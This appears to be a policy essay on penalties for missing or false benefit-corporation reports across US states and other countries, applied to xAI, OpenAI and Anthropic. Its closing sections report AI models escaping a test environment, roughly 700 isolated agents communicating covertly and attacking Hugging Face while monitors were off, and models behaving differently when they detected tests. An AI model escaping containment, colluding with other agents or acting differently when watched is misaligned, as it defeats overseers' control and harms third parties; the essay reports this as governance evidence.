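When Murray compared the state statutes in 2015, a few had an express penalty for failing to report and most had none. That still seems to be true. The Grunin Center found that no state made relevant changes to its existing social enterprise laws in 2024 or 2025, but states could have added penalties between 2015 and 2024, and nobody seems to have published a newer comparison of all the statutes.

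In Minnesota, New Hampshire and New Jersey, a company that does not report risks losing its legal status or its existence. Florida and Nevada instead help shareholders go to court. None of the five states fines companies for failing to report, although Minnesota charges a reinstatement fee that works much like a fine.

Other states require companies to report but set no penalty for failing to do so. Tennessee's section, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Notice of Meetings*, gives companies four months after the end of the fiscal year to send shareholders a report, and sets no penalty for those that don't. New York's section, in FindLaw's *Annual benefit report* (2026), refers to the report "as filed under this section", so New York now appears to require filing, which it did not do according to Murray's 2015 list. After the filing rule, the section sets no penalty and adds only that the benefit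 report is in addition to a company's other reports.

### Suing for a report

The default remedy is the benefit enforcement proceeding, set out in section 305 of the model legislation, which Prince reprints in *B Lab Statutory Model*. This proceeding is the only way to sue a benefit corporation for failing to pursue its public benefit or for breaching any duty in the benefit-corporation law. Section 305 doesn't mention reports, but publishing one is among those duties, so the rule covers a missing report.

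The company itself can sue, but the board that failed to produce the report is unlikely to do so. Otherwise, the plaintiff must have owned, alone or as part of a group, at least 2% of a class of the company's shares or 5% of its parent company at the time of the failure. These owners sue on the company's behalf, so any award normally goes to the company. The benefit-corporation chapters in New Hampshire and Nevada also let a director sue, along with anyone else named in the company's articles of incorporation.

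The 2% threshold applies only in some states (Murray counted eight in 2015), but it matters a good deal there. In a family business, anyone with 2% of the shares probably helps run the company. In a company worth $1 billion with a single class of shares, 2% costs $20 million. Nevada's wording may be stricter, because it gives the right to "a shareholder" with 2% and doesn't mention groups, so small shareholders might not be able to combine their holdings.

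Customers, employees and neighbors can't sue unless the company's articles allow it. Directors must consider their interests, but under New Hampshire and Nevada law, directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's purpose is supposed to benefit them. Murray points out that a customer couldn't sue even if the company admitted to them that it had no report.

Even an eligible shareholder has little reason to sue. Section 305 protects the company from monetary damages for failing to pursue or create public benefit. That protection doesn't mention reports, but it would be hard to show that a missing report had cost the company any money. The shareholder would therefore pay lawyers to obtain, at best, an order to write a report, and lawyers who work for a share of the damages would earn nothing. Murray acknowledges, however, that impact investors, who want social as well as financial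 returns, might get results just by threatening to sue.

Lawsuits against benefit corporations seem rare in general. An earlier annual report from the Grunin Center describes Impact Makers as "one of the first benefit corporations involved in a lawsuit in the United States".

In *To “B” or not to “B”*, Burba (2017) proposes two ways for outsiders to enforce directors' duties. A small, identifiable group with a special interest in the company's public purpose could sue the board through its own appointed director. People without the right to sue could petition the state attorney general, who would pursue only particularly egregious behavior. Outsiders' cases would also need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require. Burba is mainly concerned with directors who neglect the company's purpose. The petition is less suited to missing reports, which are easy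 to prove but which few attorneys general would call egregious.

### Five states that go further

| State | Trigger | Sanction | Who enforces it | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | No report filed before April 1 | Loss of status and a forced change of name | Secretary of state, who must act | Late filing and a total fee of $540 or more, within 30 days |
| New Hampshire | Failure to make the report available | Dissolution of the company | Secretary of state, who must act | Application for reinstatement |
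| New Jersey | No report filed for two years | Loss of status | Department of the Treasury, which may act | Filing a report |
| Florida | Failure to deliver the report to shareholders | Court order to provide it, possibly with costs | A shareholder who has asked for a copy | Not needed, because the company keeps its status |
| Nevada | Failure to deliver the report or post it online | Benefit enforcement proceeding, possibly with costs | The company, a director, or an owner above the 2% or 5% threshold | Not needed, because the company keeps its status |

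Florida's statute fixes some of the problems with the ordinary lawsuit. Any shareholder who has asked for the report can go to the local circuit court, however few shares they own. The court can order the company to provide the report "summarily", which means without a full trial, and can make the company pay the shareholder's legal costs. The same rule applies to social purpose corporations, a related legal form. Florida companies must also post their reports online, but a customer who finds no report there can't use this procedure, because it covers only delivery to shareholders.

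Nevada's chapter expressly allows a benefit enforcement proceeding over a missing report, whether the company failed to send it to shareholders or to post it. In 2015, Murray found no other state with such a provision. The provision removes one argument a company might make in its defense, but the plaintiff still has to meet the ownership threshold. The court can also award the plaintiff's costs if the company had no justification for its failure.

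Loss of status is a mild penalty under New Jersey's statute, as of January 2024. The department doesn't have to remove a company's status after two years without a report, and if it does, the company can regain it automatically by filing one. The filing fee is $70, with no added charge for being late. The statute also doesn't clearly require the company to supply the reports it missed.

### Minnesota's deadline

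Minnesota has the most developed sanctions. Under Minnesota Statutes' *Annual Benefit Report* (2025), a company must file a report signed by its chief executive before April 1 each year. If it doesn't, the secretary of state "shall revoke" its status as a benefit corporation, and cannot excuse a company that has a good reason. The original law, in Minnesota Statutes (2014), gave companies another 90 days after the due date to file, but the legislature removed this extension in 2015.

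The company then has 30 days to file and pay for reinstatement. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Public Benefit Corporation Information* lists the total as $540 by mail or $560 in person. The mail price is about fifteen times the ordinary $35 mail filing fee. If the company pays, its status resumes retroactively from the date of revocation.

A company that doesn't seek reinstatement must amend its articles and remove the benefit-corporation label from its name. Since 2015, a company that keeps the label has automatically expired as a legal entity 30 days after losing its status. A company that doesn't respond to any of its mail could therefore lose its status in April and expire in May.

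If the company deliberately failed to file and lost its status as a result, shareholders can also make it buy their shares at fair value. For a large company, this could be the most serious part of the law, since $560 is negligible but buying out investors who own a fifth of its shares would be a significant expense.

Minnesota makes some effort to keep companies from losing their status by accident. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Business Services Newsletter* (2026) reminded companies of the March 31 deadline and the consequences of missing it. The Secretary of State's *Annual Benefit Report* form warns that a late company will lose its status "without further notice". But the statute requires the secretary of state to notify the company of the revocation, so a company that reads the letter promptly should still have time to pay for reinstatement.

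It isn't clear how many companies have lost their status this way. The secretary of state's page explains the penalty but doesn't give the number of revocations. A researcher could get a rough figure by comparing the companies that filed in successive years, but some that stopped filing would have closed or given up the status voluntarily. Murray presumed that compliance would be much higher in states like Minnesota. This is plausible, though revocation would raise the rate even if it persuaded nobody to report, because it removes companies that don't report from the count.

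### New Hampshire's threat of dissolution

On paper, New Hampshire's chapter is even harsher. The secretary of state "shall administratively dissolve" a company that fails to make its benefit report available. By contrast, under New Hampshire Revised Statutes' *Grounds for Administrative Dissolution*, the secretary of state may start to dissolve a company that is 12 months late with the ordinary annual report every corporation must file, but doesn't have to.

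New Hampshire was slow to use this power. NH Business Review's *B Corp’s paperwork puzzle* looked at the state's 55 benefit corporations two years after the law took effect and found no public report from any company that owed one. More than two dozen were well past the due date for their first report, and the rest were too new to owe one. Some recent filings, however, may have been unavailable while the state rebuilt its database.

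The state sent companies a reminder by mail and email after their first missed report. It planned to send a notice of potential dissolution only after a second missed year, and no company had existed long enough to reach that stage.

Patience made sense because some of these companies had become benefit corporations by mistake. Ordinary companies and benefit corporations used the same form, on which the founder had to choose between "is" and "is not" in a sentence full of legal references. The state's list of benefit corporations included pizza shops, convenience stores and businesses set up to buy Dunkin' Donuts franchises. NH Business Review confirmed five mistakes. One was Silver Lake Home Center, a lumberyard and hardware store that had been on the list for well over a year when the reporter told its owner. Another, the game developer Tabletop Tycoon, had used a lawyer to file its papers.

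Dissolving a lumberyard because someone selected the wrong word on a form would be absurd, and I doubt many officials would want to do it. Very severe penalties generally have this problem. If the only sanction is dissolution, officials will hesitate to use it against a business that just forgot some paperwork. Reinstatement makes the penalty less drastic, and New Hampshire has dropped the hearing it used to require for late reinstatement, according to RASi, a company that handles state filings for businesses. But owners will also fear dissolution less if they can easily reverse it.

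In New Hampshire, if someone wins a benefit enforcement proceeding by showing that a company failed to pursue its public benefit, the secretary of state may revoke its benefit-corporation status. The company can keep its legal existence, and perhaps even its status. But the law requires the state to dissolve a company for a missing report, and it is hard to see why that failure should carry the heavier penalty.

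### False reports go unpunished

The special rules in all five states concern missing reports. A strict official could perhaps extend some of them to nearly empty reports. Minnesota, for example, requires "the annual benefit report required by this section", and a company that leaves out most of the required contents has arguably not filed that report. Where the law requires a third-party standard, the secretary of state could, without knowing anything about the business, reject a document that doesn't name one.

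A false report is much harder to catch. Minnesota's statute expressly provides that nobody outside the company has to audit, certify or otherwise evaluate the report. A company could keep its status by filing invented figures, signed by its chief executive, on March 31, while a more honest company that filed a day late would lose its status, at least until it paid the fee.

Signing the report does carry some risk. Minnesota's standard business filing forms warn signers that they are subject to the penalties for perjury, as if they had signed under oath. A chief executive who knowingly filed false statements of fact might therefore be committing a crime. But a prosecutor would have to suspect that the report was false and prove that the signer knew. Much of a benefit report is also opinion, and it would be very difficult to prosecute someone for writing that the company had made "good progress"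 on its environmental goals.

The perjury rule is still useful because it gives executives a reason to ask their staff where the numbers came from. It would be more useful if someone were assigned to check those numbers.

### Losing status as a way out

Murray also objects to Minnesota's approach because some companies might want to lose their benefit-corporation status. A benefit corporation that wants to drop its public purpose usually needs the approval of a large majority of its shareholders to become an ordinary company. In New Hampshire and Nevada, at least two-thirds of each class of shares must approve, including classes that normally have no vote. If the state revokes the company's status for failing to report, the company avoids the shareholder vote.

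Suppose a founder controls 55% of a company and wants to drop its public purpose, while investors with the other 45% want to keep it. Under a two-thirds rule, the founder would lose the vote. But if the founder also controls the board, the company can skip its report and let the state remove the purpose. The investors would then lose the legal commitment to the public that the company had when they bought their shares.

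Minnesota's buyout right is meant to prevent this, but shareholders have to show that the company intentionally failed to file. Murray thinks proving intent may be extremely difficult. The founder can claim to have forgotten the deadline, and the company's emails may not show otherwise. The buyout also does nothing for employees or customers who wanted the company to keep its purpose.

Murray presents this as a risk and doesn't name any company that has done it. Leaving also has some consequences, since the company has to change its name and answer questions from any shareholders who notice. But the objection seems right to me as a criticism of the design, because revocation punishes a company for breaking a promise by releasing it from that promise. New Jersey's version has the same flaw, because a company that forfeits its status is "no longer subject to" the benefit-corporation law.

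Murray prefers fines, followed eventually by dissolution if the company still doesn't report. A fine leaves the company's public purpose in place, so a founder who wanted to escape that purpose would gain nothing by paying it. The state can also start with a small fine, which officials are more likely to impose than they are to carry out New Hampshire's threat to dissolve the company.

Murray also likes Florida's provision for awarding legal costs and suggests that states might let customers, employees and other affected groups sue over missing reports. To reassure managers, these groups would have to send the board a demand letter and wait a reasonable time before suing, and would pay the company's costs if their case was frivolous. This seems a sensible compromise, because a company could end almost any legitimate dispute by publishing the report it already owed.

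### The case for light penalties

There are decent arguments against penalizing ordinary benefit corporations more heavily. Many of these companies are tiny, and their owners may not have a lawyer who knows the rules. The founder of Tabletop Tycoon told NH Business Review that the new form was more expensive because it meant asking accountants and attorneys more questions. Heavier penalties would add to that expense, since owners would want advice on how to avoid them.

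The status is also voluntary. An ordinary corporation can ignore the public benefit and never owe a benefit report. If a state punishes only the companies that volunteered to do more, some will stop volunteering, and the public could end up with fewer reports. I find this argument persuasive against large fines for small mistakes, but less so against penalties in general. As Murray points out, the state gives the company the flattering name "benefit corporation" in return for its promise, and can reasonably check that the company earns the name.

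Supporters of the form have also relied on the market. Erik Trojian, then B Lab's director of policy, told Murray that the market would punish companies with weak reports. Customers and investors who care about a company's social impact could take their money elsewhere. But Murray replies that there would be little need for the statutes if market pressure were enough. The low compliance that Murray found suggests that this pressure was weak.

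Another argument is that a law can create a norm even if nobody enforces it. Most people return a lost wallet without thinking about the penalty for keeping it, and managers might similarly come to see reporting as part of running a benefit corporation. Murray accepts that laws can create norms but thinks this takes at least occasional enforcement, or a judge's public criticism of an offender. If managers learn that most of their peers don't report and face no consequences, they may come to see reporting as optional.

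The reports may also not be worth enforcing. Murray cites the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue that lawmakers often exaggerate the benefits of mandatory disclosure and underestimate its costs. If nobody reads a lumberyard's benefit report, requiring one wastes the owner's time. It is less clear that requiring a report would be a waste for a company whose products affect millions of people.

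Most of these arguments depend on the company being small, and they support exempting small companies better than they support weak penalties for all. Murray suggests such an exemption, preferably for companies with annual revenue of up to something like $1 million, or even $100,000, and would let exempt companies report voluntarily. A threshold of $1 billion, which securities regulators use for other purposes, would have exempted virtually every benefit corporation in 2015.

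## Have other countries enforced such reports better?

Britain has done better at getting companies to file. Its community interest companies seem to file nearly all the reports they owe, while Murray found reports from only 8 of 100 American benefit corporations. But Britain does very little to check whether the reports are true. France, Italy and the Canadian province of British Columbia have tried other remedies, including an outside verifier, the law on misleading advertising and an offense of failing to report.

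### Britain's community interest companies

A community interest company (CIC) is a limited company that exists to benefit a community. It can pay investors a return, but the return must be "balanced and reasonable", according to Companies House's *An introduction to community interest companies* (2023). An "asset lock" stops the company from transferring assets for less than they are worth, unless the transfer benefits the community. A CIC can't become an ordinary company, so its owners can't escape their promise by failing to report, as Murray feared owners of benefit corporations might in Minnesota.

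In Britain, an official called the Regulator of Community Interest Companies has to approve each application to become a community interest company, whereas a lumberyard in New Hampshire could become a benefit corporation by accident. *Part 2 Community interest companies*, from a 2004 statute, requires the regulator to be satisfied that the company will pass the "community interest test". A company passes if a reasonable person might consider that its activities benefit the community.

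Section 34 of the same statute, the *Companies (Audit, Investigations and Community Enterprise) Act 2004* (2004), requires the directors to report on the company's activities every financial year. The Office of the Regulator of Community Interest Companies' *Regulator’s status, role, function and location* (2024) lists the report's contents: how the company benefited the community, whom it consulted and with what outcome, and what it paid to directors, investors and lenders. The list doesn't include an assessment against a third-party standard. The office also publishes a form, *CIC34*, in simplified and detailed versions with completed examples. The Vermont companies that complained about a lack of guidance might have wanted something similar.

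*The Community Interest Company (Amendment) Regulations 2012* require every CIC to send this report to Companies House, which keeps Britain's company register. The report is due at the same time as the company's accounts, and small companies are not exempt. Companies House then forwards a copy to the regulator.

### How many companies file

Murray mentions in a footnote that the British regulator had achieved "nearly 100% reporting compliance" among more than 10,000 companies, on a budget of under £300,000. The figure is second-hand, from a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, and is now over ten years old.

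The official figures since then broadly support it. The Regulator of Community Interest Companies (2025) counted 37,081 CICs in March 2025 and 23,202 reports filed over the previous year. That ratio, 63%, understates compliance because a new private company usually has 21 months to file its first accounts. Roughly 13,800 of the CICs had registered within the previous 21 months, if registrations were spread evenly through the year to March 2024. That leaves about 23,300 companies old enough to owe a report, almost exactly the number filed.

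The method is rough, since the same calculation gives about 101% for each of the two previous years. Some companies file early, others file a year late, and some of the newest had probably already closed. Companies that never file may also drop out of the count when they dissolve, as Minnesota companies do when they lose their status. But even if all 3,832 CICs that dissolved in 2024–25 had owed a report and not filed it, the rate would still be about 86%.

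The regulator's office spent £380,212 that year, or about £10 per company. Companies paid £473,670 in fees, or £15 per application or report. This suggests that a small fee can pay for much of the administrative work that may have discouraged American states from requiring companies to file reports, although Companies House probably bears some costs outside the regulator's budget.

### Small, automatic fines

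The 2012 regulations apply the existing sanctions for late accounts to late CIC reports. According to Companies House's *Late filing penalties*, a private company pays £150 if its accounts are up to a month late, rising to £1,500 after six months. The penalty doubles if the company is late two years in a row. Failing to file is also a criminal offense for which a court can fine the directors personally, and the registrar can move to strike the company off the register.

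The guidance also says that the penalty "only applies to accounts", which seems to conflict with the 2012 regulations. Companies House wrote the guidance for all kinds of companies, so it may have left out the special rule for CICs. The difference would matter only to a company that filed its accounts on time without its CIC report.

Companies House sends penalty notices automatically, so no official has to decide whether a company deserves one. A company can appeal, but its appeal is likely to succeed only in exceptional circumstances, such as a fire that destroys its records just before the deadline. The guidance lists excuses that probably won't work on their own, including that the company is dormant, can't afford the penalty or doesn't know the filing rules. Several of Murray's American companies could have offered one of these excuses.

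This is close to the fines Murray recommended for American states, and £150 is low enough to impose on a small organization, such as a repair café, that forgets to file its paperwork.

### A regulator that doesn't investigate

On paper, the regulator has strong powers to deal with false reports. Part 2 of the 2004 statute lets it investigate a company, sue on the company's behalf, suspend or remove its directors, and appoint a manager to run it. The regulator can also appoint an auditor to examine the company's annual accounts and report on any matters the regulator specifies. The regulator pays for this audit, so the auditor doesn't depend on the company for income.

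The statute lets the regulator use these powers only as far as necessary to maintain confidence in CICs, and replace directors only for specific reasons, such as mismanagement or a failure to pursue the community's interest. A missing report isn't one of those reasons, though a company that repeatedly failed to file might count as mismanaged.

The regulator doesn't seem to use these powers. The office received 36 complaints in 2024–25 and opened no formal investigations. Preston (2026), in *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog*, found that earlier annual reports were similar. In 2022–23 the regulator was "delighted" that it had not needed to investigate any of the 28,878 companies then on the register.

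One explanation is that most of these companies do nothing wrong. Many are small and local, and a repair café that overstates how many appliances it has repaired does little harm. The regulator's latest annual report features four such companies and reprints their own figures, with no sign that anyone checked them. For example, Market Harborough Fixers estimates that its repairs prevented 4,688 kg of waste.

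But other bodies do find problems with CICs. The Fundraising Regulator, which oversees charitable fundraising, received 73 complaints about them in the year to August 2025, twice as many as the CIC regulator received in 2024–25. Preston mentions that a court fined one CIC for unlicensed street collections, and that another's directors were fined after admitting similar offenses. These cases concern fundraising rather than false reports, but they support Preston's suspicion that the CIC regulator gets few complaints because few people know it exists.

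A lack of money is a better excuse. In 2024 the regulator worked part-time and had seven staff. The Charity Commission, which oversees charities in England and Wales, has a budget of £37.9 million for about 170,000 charities, or about £220 each. Charities get tax benefits that CICs don't, so the government has more reason to watch them, but the CIC regulator's £10 per company won't pay for many investigations. That budget may not grow. Enterprise Nation's *Government proposes merging community interest companies regulator with Companies House* (2025) describes the proposed merger as part of a plan to cut administrative costs for businesses.

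Outsiders also have difficulty judging the regulator's work. *Complaints about CICs*, published by the Office of the Regulator of Community Interest Companies, records a freedom of information request for the number of complaints, investigations and forced closures each year, along with company names and other details. The office refused, saying that people had given it the information in confidence. Confidentiality is a reasonable argument for withholding a complainant's allegations, but a weak one for withholding a yearly total.

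### A verifier in France

France made an outside check part of the legal form, a requirement that the drafters of the American model legislation deliberately avoided. Since 2019, a French company has been able to call itself a *société à mission*, or company with a mission, if it sets out social and environmental objectives in its articles and meets certain other conditions. A mission committee, with at least one employee among its members, monitors the company's progress and reports to shareholders every year. An independent body verifies whether the company is meeting its objectives.

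Under the French Commercial Code, the first verification must take place within 18 months of the company registering its new status, and later ones at least every two years. Companies with fewer than 50 employees get 24 months for the first and can wait three years for the next. The verifier needs accreditation from Cofrac, France's national accreditation body, or a foreign equivalent. It can examine the company's documents and visit its premises. It must give a reasoned opinion, which the company must publish on its website.

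A company doesn't automatically lose its label after an adverse opinion. But if the verifier finds that the company has missed even one of its objectives, or if the company skips the verification, the public prosecutor or anyone with an interest in the matter can ask a court to order the company to remove the label from its documents. This lets many more people act than American law does. The order removes only the label, so shareholders would still have to vote to take the objectives out of the articles.

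The main weakness of the French law is that the company writes its own objectives. A company that promises to "raise awareness" of recycling can satisfy a verifier much more easily than one that promises to halve its waste. The law requires an outside audit but no outside standard, the reverse of most American laws. The company also chooses and pays its verifier.

French law at least produces a regular opinion from someone who has seen the evidence. Its consequences depend on how often verifiers criticize the companies that pay them and whether anyone then goes to court. The British regulator has not used its powers, which is a good reason not to assume that the French opinions have consequences.

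### Advertising law in Italy and an offense in British Columbia

Italy introduced a version of the benefit corporation, the *società benefit*, in 2016. These companies must publish a yearly report that assesses their impact against an outside standard, much as in America. If one doesn't pursue the benefit it promised, the competition authority can fine it under Italy's rules on misleading advertising and unfair commercial practices.

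This treats the company's legal status as a claim to its customers, which makes sense when the company uses that status to sell things. Enforcement falls to an authority that already investigates false claims and can demand documents, and customers can complain to it without owning shares. But the authority has to do this work within its existing resources, so it must divide its attention between vague benefit reports and every other misleading advertisement in Italy. Riso found in 2025 that the reports' quality was generally low, so the threat of enforcement has not been enough to make them good.

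British Columbia has had benefit companies since 2020. They also assess themselves against a third-party standard, but failing to produce the report is an offense, so the province can punish a company even if none of its shareholders care. That requires a prosecutor, though, who is unlikely to put a small company's late paperwork ahead of more serious cases. Britain mostly avoids this problem because its late-filing penalties don't need a prosecutor.

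### What gets companies to report

British companies probably file because of the register and the automatic penalty. Verification can't be the reason, because the law doesn't require any. Fear of an investigation is also an unlikely reason, since nearly all the companies filed in a year when the regulator investigated none of them. Companies House could probably get similar results without a specialized regulator by treating the report as another document that every CIC must file with its accounts.

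The register matters because officials can use it to see who owes a report and whether it has arrived. Most American states keep no such record of benefit reports, so a penalty would achieve little there until officials knew whom to penalize.

The comparison can't separate the effects of the register and the penalty, because CICs have been subject to both. CICs also differ from American benefit corporations in ways that probably help compliance. Their founders accepted limits on their profits and passed a test before they could register, so they may be more committed to the purpose than founders who ticked a box. Many CICs also depend on grants, which gives them a good reason to keep their filings up to date. Active Youth NI, one of the companies in the regulator's report, gets about 30% of its income from grants.

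The French approach is more relevant to frontier AI developers, because a £1,500 fine would hardly affect them and their reports are more likely to be empty or false than missing. A law could combine a register and automatic fines with outside verification, but none of these four places provides good evidence of how well that would work.

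## Which AI developers are already under these laws, and what have they reported?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both benefit corporations, and xAI was one for about a year. xAI doesn't seem to have written the one report it probably owed. OpenAI has promised to publish a report every year, but as of September 2026 it had not published the first. Anthropic has to report only to its stockholders.

| Developer | Legal form | Report owed | Who must receive it |
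|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Nevada benefit corporation, April 2023 to May 2024 | Yearly | Shareholders and the public |
| OpenAI Group | Delaware PBC since October 2025 | Every two years by statute, yearly by agreement | Stockholders by statute, the public by agreement |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC since 2021 | Every two years | Stockholders |
| Google and Meta | Ordinary corporations | None | Nobody |

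### xAI's missing report

Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, was formed in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit company. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, xAI amended its charter the next month to become a benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was just the usual statutory definition of general public benefit, which is not specific to AI. By May 9, 2024, xAI had amended its charter again to drop the status.

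Nevada appears to share the model legislation's deadline of 120 days after the end of the fiscal year. If xAI's fiscal year ended in December, its report on 2023 was due on April 29, 2024, at most ten days before the company left. A report would also have been due before xAI left if its fiscal year ended at any other time between the conversion and early January 2024. If the year ended in March, xAI left before any report was due.

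MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarizes a CNBC investigation, states that xAI failed to deliver annual reports on its social and environmental impact. The plural "reports" slightly overstates the failure, because xAI held the status for 13 months and gave it up in early May, so it could have missed at most one deadline. The article includes no explanation from xAI, so its reasons for leaving are guesswork.

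If xAI had remained a benefit corporation, it would have owed a report on 2024 by the end of April 2025 that assessed its environmental performance. About a month after it dropped the status, xAI began running dozens of natural gas turbines to power its data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, later sued, alleging that xAI had violated the Clean Air Act. Nothing suggests that xAI dropped the status because of the turbines, but Memphis residents lost a report that should have covered the turbines.

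Hardly anyone noticed for 15 months that xAI had dropped its benefit-corporation status, although the change was in Nevada's public records. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that uses the law to promote safer technology, drew attention to it in August 2025. xAI still described itself to the court as a "Nevada benefit corporation" when it sued OpenAI in November 2024, six months after dropping the status. In May 2025, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff was still calling it "a public benefit corporation founded by Musk".

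This may well have been an honest mistake, since CNBC thought even Toberoff was unaware of the change. But Musk's side was in court to argue that OpenAI had abandoned its public mission, so it had good reason to check xAI's own status. Customers had little chance of knowing that status if the company's own lawyers could get it wrong.

Nevada law expressly lets a company's directors and larger shareholders sue over a missing report, but there is no sign that any of xAI's directors or shareholders did. xAI was privately held, and its investors presumably cared more about Grok than about a benefit report.

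### OpenAI's promise to two attorneys general

OpenAI's public report results from negotiations over its restructuring. Delaware law would have let it report only to stockholders. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and it originally proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, credits Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, with prompting OpenAI to keep the for-profit arm under the nonprofit. Jennings then secured further commitments before deciding not to object to the final plan.

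California Attorney General Bonta and OpenAI signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on October 27, 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, counts 20 concessions to California and Delaware. The most important is that OpenAI Group's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also stop the release of a model. The attorneys general meet OpenAI's leaders regularly and can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to evaluate big decisions, according to the blogger jeanne-s (2026). The nonprofit must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control.

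This is much closer supervision than any state gives an ordinary benefit corporation. But the attorneys general had this leverage because they supervise charities, and OpenAI's parent was one. They had no similar leverage over xAI, which began as a business. The Grunin Center says OpenAI's size and visibility probably explain much of the scrutiny, and smaller companies that drift from their missions are unlikely to get the same attention.

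OpenAI promised "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its Mission". The promise includes no metrics or outside benchmark, and the word "demonstrate" presupposes that there was progress. Unlike the model legislation, the promise doesn't require OpenAI to disclose obstacles, so OpenAI could keep it by listing good things that people did with ChatGPT.

OpenAI's restructuring closed in late October 2025, so a strict reading of "annually" would make the first report due in late October 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) described the report as still unpublished that September. It isn't clear whether the company has published it since, and the quoted promise sets no deadline.

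While it waited, Not For Private Gain listed eight topics that the report should cover:

- what counts as a "safety and security" decision
- when and how the Safety and Security Committee has used its powers
- what staff, money and access to technology the committee has
- how OpenAI told the committee about safety incidents
- how directors who sit on both the nonprofit and for-profit boards handle conflicts between them
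- how OpenAI would carry out its old promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence first
- whether the nonprofit would keep its powers if OpenAI sold shares to the public
- how the board decides which directors are independent

None of these topics covers whether OpenAI's products have benefited humanity, although the report is meant to describe progress toward that goal. Leaving this out is sensible because there is no agreed way to measure benefit to humanity, whereas someone could check, for example, how many people work for the committee. Not For Private Gain asks for numbers on the committee's resources so that readers can compare one year with the next.

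### What the public learned without a report

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and around 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible. It later acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

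The incident shows what a mission report would need to contain. The agreements gave the nonprofit's committee authority over this kind of decision, but Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about earlier escapes. A company that wanted to look good could describe the committee's powers at length and leave out what it did in the weeks before the attack.

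The best public evidence that the committee has acted comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. That is encouraging, but this kind of fact belongs in a yearly report, since people outside OpenAI might never have heard about it without the trial.

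OpenAI has met at least one of its more precise commitments, which was to appoint within a year a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a very critical assessment of the first year, records that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined on September 9, about six weeks before the deadline. The report card calls this "the bare minimum", since the other nine directors sit on both boards. That may be fair, but the commitment was specific enough for critics to identify the requirement, the deadline and the date OpenAI met it, which they won't be able to do for "progress toward its Mission".

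California has also sued over the Hugging Face attack. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. OpenAI Group PBC is a defendant, but the statutes listed on the front page concern unfair competition and public nuisance, not benefit corporations.

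This resembles Italy's use of its rules on misleading advertising. If the allegations are true, OpenAI made the kind of false statement about safety that a benefit report could easily repeat, and only an attack on another company exposed it.

### Anthropic's stockholders-only statement

Anthropic has been a PBC since 2021. Its purpose in its first certificate of incorporation was to develop AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026). Later versions refer instead to "the long term benefit of humanity". Both wordings are so broad that a board could count almost any successful product as progress.

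Willison also points out that Anthropic, unlike a nonprofit, doesn't have to file public documents with the tax authorities every year. As a private company, it could meet its legal duty by giving a statement only to its investors.

Anthropic's stock market listing has made it harder to keep its benefit statement private. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 in November, and they now trade on the Nasdaq. Delaware still requires a statement only for stockholders, but anyone, including a journalist, can now get the right to receive the next one by buying a share.

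Securities law has already produced more disclosure than Delaware's benefit rules require. Anthropic had to explain its risks to potential investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, picks out three admissions: Anthropic's models have behaved differently when they detected a test, its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment, and it may lose visibility into its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Companies don't usually volunteer facts like these in a public-benefit report, but they include them in a prospectus because investors who lose money can sue over omissions.

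A prospectus is still a poor substitute for a benefit report. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the filing for including little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. Securities law mostly covers harms that could affect the share price, and investors might lose nothing if a model seriously harms people who never find out who caused it.

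The government doesn't vouch for the contents of a prospectus either. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the usual warning that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. Outside accountants audit a listed company's financial statements, but nobody has to audit its account of how well it monitors its models.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

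Anthropic has added its own safeguard to the PBC form, called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees have expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. The trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets the trustees elect directors. The idea is that trustees who don't profit from Anthropic's success will choose directors willing to give up some of it for safety.

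In the prospectus, Anthropic describes the directors in the trust's class as a majority of the board, but the trust doesn't fully control that majority. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust elects three of the seven directors on its own. The other stockholders elect three more, and the founders hold 50.1% of that vote, enough to fill those seats themselves. The trust nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

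*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That seems a little dismissive, because good governance is useful when a company faces a difficult safety decision. But the trust exists to choose directors, and treating it as an auditor would be a mistake. Trustees who rely on management for information could approve a safety claim with no way to know it was false.

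### Who can sue a Delaware PBC?

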